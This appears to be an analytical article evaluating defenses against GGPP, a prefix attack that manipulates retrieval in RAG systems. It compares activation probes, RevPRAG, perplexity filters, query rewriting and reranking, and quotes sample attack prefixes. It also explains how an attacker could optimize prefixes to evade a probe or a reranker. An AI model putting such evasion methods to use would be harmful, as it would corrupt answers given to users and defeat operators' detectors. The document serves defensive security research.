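The idea for the probes came from causal tracing, a technique for finding which parts of a model carry a piece of information. Researchers corrupt some of the model's internal states so that it no longer produces the right output, then restore one state at a time. If restoring a state brings back much of the right output, that state carried information the model needed.

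Hu and colleagues traced GPT-J on a question about a Nobel winner, with and without a GGPP prefix. In every layer, they tracked attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components showed activity at the winner's name, but this activity disappeared when the prefix was added.

The prefix plausibly disturbs how the model processes the name. But any five extra tokens would change the activations somewhat, and the traces include no harmless prefix for comparison. The traces are a good enough reason to try building a detector, but they aren't evidence that it will work.

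### The two probes

SATe adapts an older method, the SAT probe, which predicts factual errors from the attention a model gives to the key words of a question. SATe reads the attention weights from every layer. Each weight sets how much one token draws on another, and each layer has several sets of weights, called heads. Every head has one weight per pair of tokens, so the number of inputs is

layers × heads × tokens²

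Hu and colleagues padded every question to 100 tokens, so adding a five-token prefix brings the total to 105. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so SATe receives 32 × 32 × 105² = 11,289,600 numbers per query.

ACT reads only the last layer's activations. Mistral-7B has 4,096 of these per token, so ACT receives 4,096 × 105 = 430,080 numbers, about a twenty-sixth as many. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

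P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant.

The last layer is a sensible place to look for signs of the prefix because, for GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen, the embedding is the average of that layer's vectors. A prefix can't move the embedding without changing those vectors. But harmless text changes them too, and it is hard to tell the two kinds of change apart.

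ACT is also much faster. For Mistral-7B, it took 2.4 ms per query on a server CPU, compared with 58.5 ms for SATe. These times are too short to include running Mistral, but a RAG system has to run its embedding model on every query anyway. However, the defender needs white-box access to that model. A company that buys embeddings from an outside provider normally receives only the final vector, so it can't use either probe.

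### How well did they detect GGPP?

The table shows selected results. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random attacked query higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from attacked queries, and recall is the share of attacked queries that raise an alarm.

| Embedding model | Dataset | Probe | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
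| Mistral-7B | IMDB | SATe | 98.1% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | IMDB | ACT | 99.6% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| GPT-J-6B | Basketball | SATe | 98.6% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| GPT-J-6B | Basketball | ACT | 87.9% | 81.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-7B | Books | SATe | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-7B | Books | ACT | 86.4% | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Nobel winners | SATe | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Nobel winners | ACT | 99.9% | 100% | 97.7% |

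SATe had a higher AUROC than ACT on all four datasets for GPT-J and Qwen, while ACT did better on three of the four for Mistral. ACT's lowest AUROC was 86.4%, for Qwen on books, where it missed about one in five attacked queries. Both probes were nearly perfect on the Salesforce model, but GGPP used ten-token prefixes there instead of five-token ones, which gave the probes more to detect.

Hu and colleagues also tried detection on their celebrity questions, which involve no retrieval. With GPT-J, ACT reached an AUROC of 94.5% and the SAT probe 95.7%.

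### What the test left out

For each dataset, Hu and colleagues took 100 queries with their GGPP prefixes. They made 100 controls by giving the queries prefixes of the same length, built from random key tokens in each query's original passage. They trained on 120 of the 200 entries, tested on the other 80, and averaged the results over ten runs.

This design is good because both groups have prefixes and the same questions, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a prefix or identifying particular questions.

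But the control prefixes fit their questions unusually well, because they come from the passages that answer those questions. GGPP's prefixes are often garbled, like "USAolikeeper Jarith", or about someone else, like "Ernst Otto Fischer". A probe could do well by learning whether the first few tokens fit the rest of the question. It might then also flag questions that begin with a greeting or a pasted heading. Hu and colleagues did not test ordinary questions that had no prefix, contained typos, or followed unrelated harmless text.

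The training set of 120 entries is also very small for classifiers of this size. ACT has more than 3,500 inputs for every training example, so it could probably fit almost any labeling of the set. Testing on the other 80 entries guards against pure memorization, but they come from the same dataset and follow the same templates. No probe was trained on film questions and then tested on questions about Nobel winners.

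### How many alarms would be real?

Half the queries in the test were attacks, but nearly all queries to a deployed system would be harmless. The following calculation shows how much this difference matters, using one of ACT's better results, for Mistral-7B on IMDB.

With equal numbers of attacked and harmless queries, the false-alarm rate follows from precision and recall:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.962 × 0.024 / 0.976 ≈ 2.4%

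Suppose one query in 1,000 is attacked. Out of 100,000 queries, 100 are attacks, and ACT catches about 96 of them. It also raises about 2,360 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless queries, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. For Qwen on books, ACT's false-alarm rate is about 17%, and fewer than one alarm in 200 is real.

A defender could raise the alarm threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would miss more attacks. Even if recall stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000 for half the alarms to be real. The 100 control queries per dataset are far too few to measure a rate that low. The 2.4% false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate, since it amounts to about one false alarm per test run.

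Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Refusing the question would annoy far more honest users than attackers, but running a second check would take an acceptable amount of compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for requests to help with cyberattacks, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model judged about 8% of the requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone.

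### Do activation probes hold up on unfamiliar inputs?

Often they don't. The evidence comes from probes that look for harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections, so the size of the drop may differ for GGPP. But most of these probes, like ACT, are simple classifiers on a language model's activations.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the training datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected only 7.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, which suggests that the probes had learned little more than vocabulary and phrasing. The probes also flagged most requests that had been made harmless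 by changes such as replacing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a bread". Hu and colleagues have no word-counting baseline for GGPP, and one might do well because their prefixes are so odd.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the drop by leaving whole datasets out of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 99.6% under ordinary cross-validation and 91.2% on the datasets left out. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. One reason is that many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognizing a prompt's source. GGPP's test avoids that shortcut because its attacked and control queries come from the same source, but it provides no evidence about other sources.

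Typos can weaken a probe. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added about three typos to each message, such as a letter from a neighboring key or a wrong punctuation mark. The recall of a probe that reads only the message's last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. A typo changes the activations greatly at the altered token, but the change mostly fades within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there recovered nearly all of the lost recall.

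ACT uses every token, so a typo near the end would probably harm it less than it harmed that probe. However, ACT also uses the start of the question, where a typo might look like part of a prefix. David and colleagues found that typos mainly caused missed attacks, but with ACT, false alarms seem at least as likely.

The wording of the added text can also help. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended an instruction to classify the message and read the activations after it. This raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points, and the meaning of the classes hardly mattered, since "A/B" worked about as well as "malicious/benign". The gain is useful but much smaller than the gaps Fomin measured for ordinary probes.

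Despite these weaknesses, Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that good results required both a better probe design and more varied training data. Even then, their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

Adapting would be easy for a GGPP attacker, who already has the embedding model's gradients. The attacker could add the probe's output to the loss, for example as

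L + μ · P(attack)

with μ setting the weight given to avoiding detection. The search would then look for a prefix that steers retrieval without raising an alarm. An attacker without the defender's probe could train a similar one and hope that the prefix fools both. The extra condition would rule out some prefixes, so the attack might succeed less often, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Checking the answer instead of the question

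*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) places the detector later, in the language model that writes the answer. By then, the model has received the question and the retrieved passages. RevPRAG reads the activations of the last input token in every layer, just before the answer starts. A neural network turns them into a vector and compares it with labeled examples, 100 by default. RevPRAG then gives the answer the label of the nearest example, either correct or poisoned.

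Across five language models and three datasets, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers, with false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 7%. If attacks were rare, say one poisoned answer in 1,000, about half the alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only slightly more than 1% would be real at a rate of 7%.

Tan and colleagues also put spelling and grammar mistakes into half of the clean passages and report no significant effect. Most of their results support this, but with GPT2-XL on Natural Questions, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.6% to 3.4%.

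RevPRAG has an advantage over ACT in principle because it is designed to detect a bad answer, not just a suspicious query. A prefix that failed to change the answer would not need an alarm. But Tan and colleagues tested it only on three corpus-poisoning attacks. Their poisoned examples are answers in which the model repeated a planted falsehood, and their correct examples are right answers based on accurate passages. GGPP would typically produce an answer based on an accurate passage about the wrong person, which fits neither group. RevPRAG might still flag such an answer, but its training data included no such cases.

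### Would simpler defenses work?

Perplexity filters, query rewriting and reranking are commonly proposed defenses that don't need access to activations. Hu and colleagues tested none of them on GGPP. Apart from the probes, they tried only the instruction to ignore irrelevant information. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared seven defenses against 13 attacks but excluded attackers who can alter the query. The tests below also involve planted documents, except Wang and Yu's, which used DeRAG's suffixes.

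**Perplexity filters.** Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token *tᵢ*. Gibberish scores high. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), planted documents that made a system refuse to answer had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for clean ones, and a filter separated them well. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) found the same for documents made with HotFlip, the method behind GGPP's token swaps, but its own more fluent documents were hard to distinguish from clean text.

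Many GGPP prefixes are garbled enough that a filter should notice them. Scoring each token separately would probably work better than averaging over the whole prompt, because the user's normal question follows the prefix and lowers the average. A prefix like "Ernst Otto Fischer" is just a name and might pass both kinds of filter.

Wang and Yu found that perplexity did not consistently separate attacked queries from clean ones, but their figures are suspiciously low. Attacked queries averaged about 1.5 on FEVER, which would mean that the model typically gave each token a probability of around two thirds. That is hard to believe for suffixes like "ruth evelyn kurdistan treaty granite". The figures may be low because the model had access to each token while scoring it. If so, the test tells us little about how well a proper perplexity filter would work.

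A text classifier also missed nearly all of DeRAG's suffixes. Its AUROC was 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rank clean queries as more suspicious than attacked ones.

**Query rewriting**, in which a language model rephrases the question before retrieval, does little against planted documents. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), the retriever still returned the planted documents more than 93% of the time after paraphrasing. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that attackers could restore their success by optimizing against several paraphrases at once.

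These results are a poor guide to GGPP, because GGPP puts its attack in the text that the rewriter changes. Rewording the question could make the prefix less effective, and a rewriter would probably drop garbled tokens. Rewriting may therefore be the most promising of the three defenses against GGPP. It could fail on readable prefixes, because a rewriter given "Ernst Otto Fischer" before a question about Richard R. Ernst might keep both names. An attacker could also try to optimize the prefix to survive rewriting.

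**Reranking.** A reranker is a second model that re-sorts the retriever's top candidates, usually by reading the question and each passage together. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), 84.6% of attacks got a planted document into the top 10 without reranking, and 73.2% did with it. Reranking added 100 to 200 ms. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) also found that reranking gives only partial protection. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports that reranking can strongly weaken earlier poisoning attacks, but that an attacker can write documents that get past it.

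GGPP's attacker can't write or edit the target passage, so a reranker should often give a low score to a passage about Fischer when the question is about Ernst. The reranker can put the original passage back on top only if that passage is among the candidates. If the system reranks 100 candidates, GGPP has to push the original out of the top 100 instead of the top 10, which should be much harder. But the reranker's input normally includes the prefix, and a prefix built from the target passage's words could mislead the reranker too.
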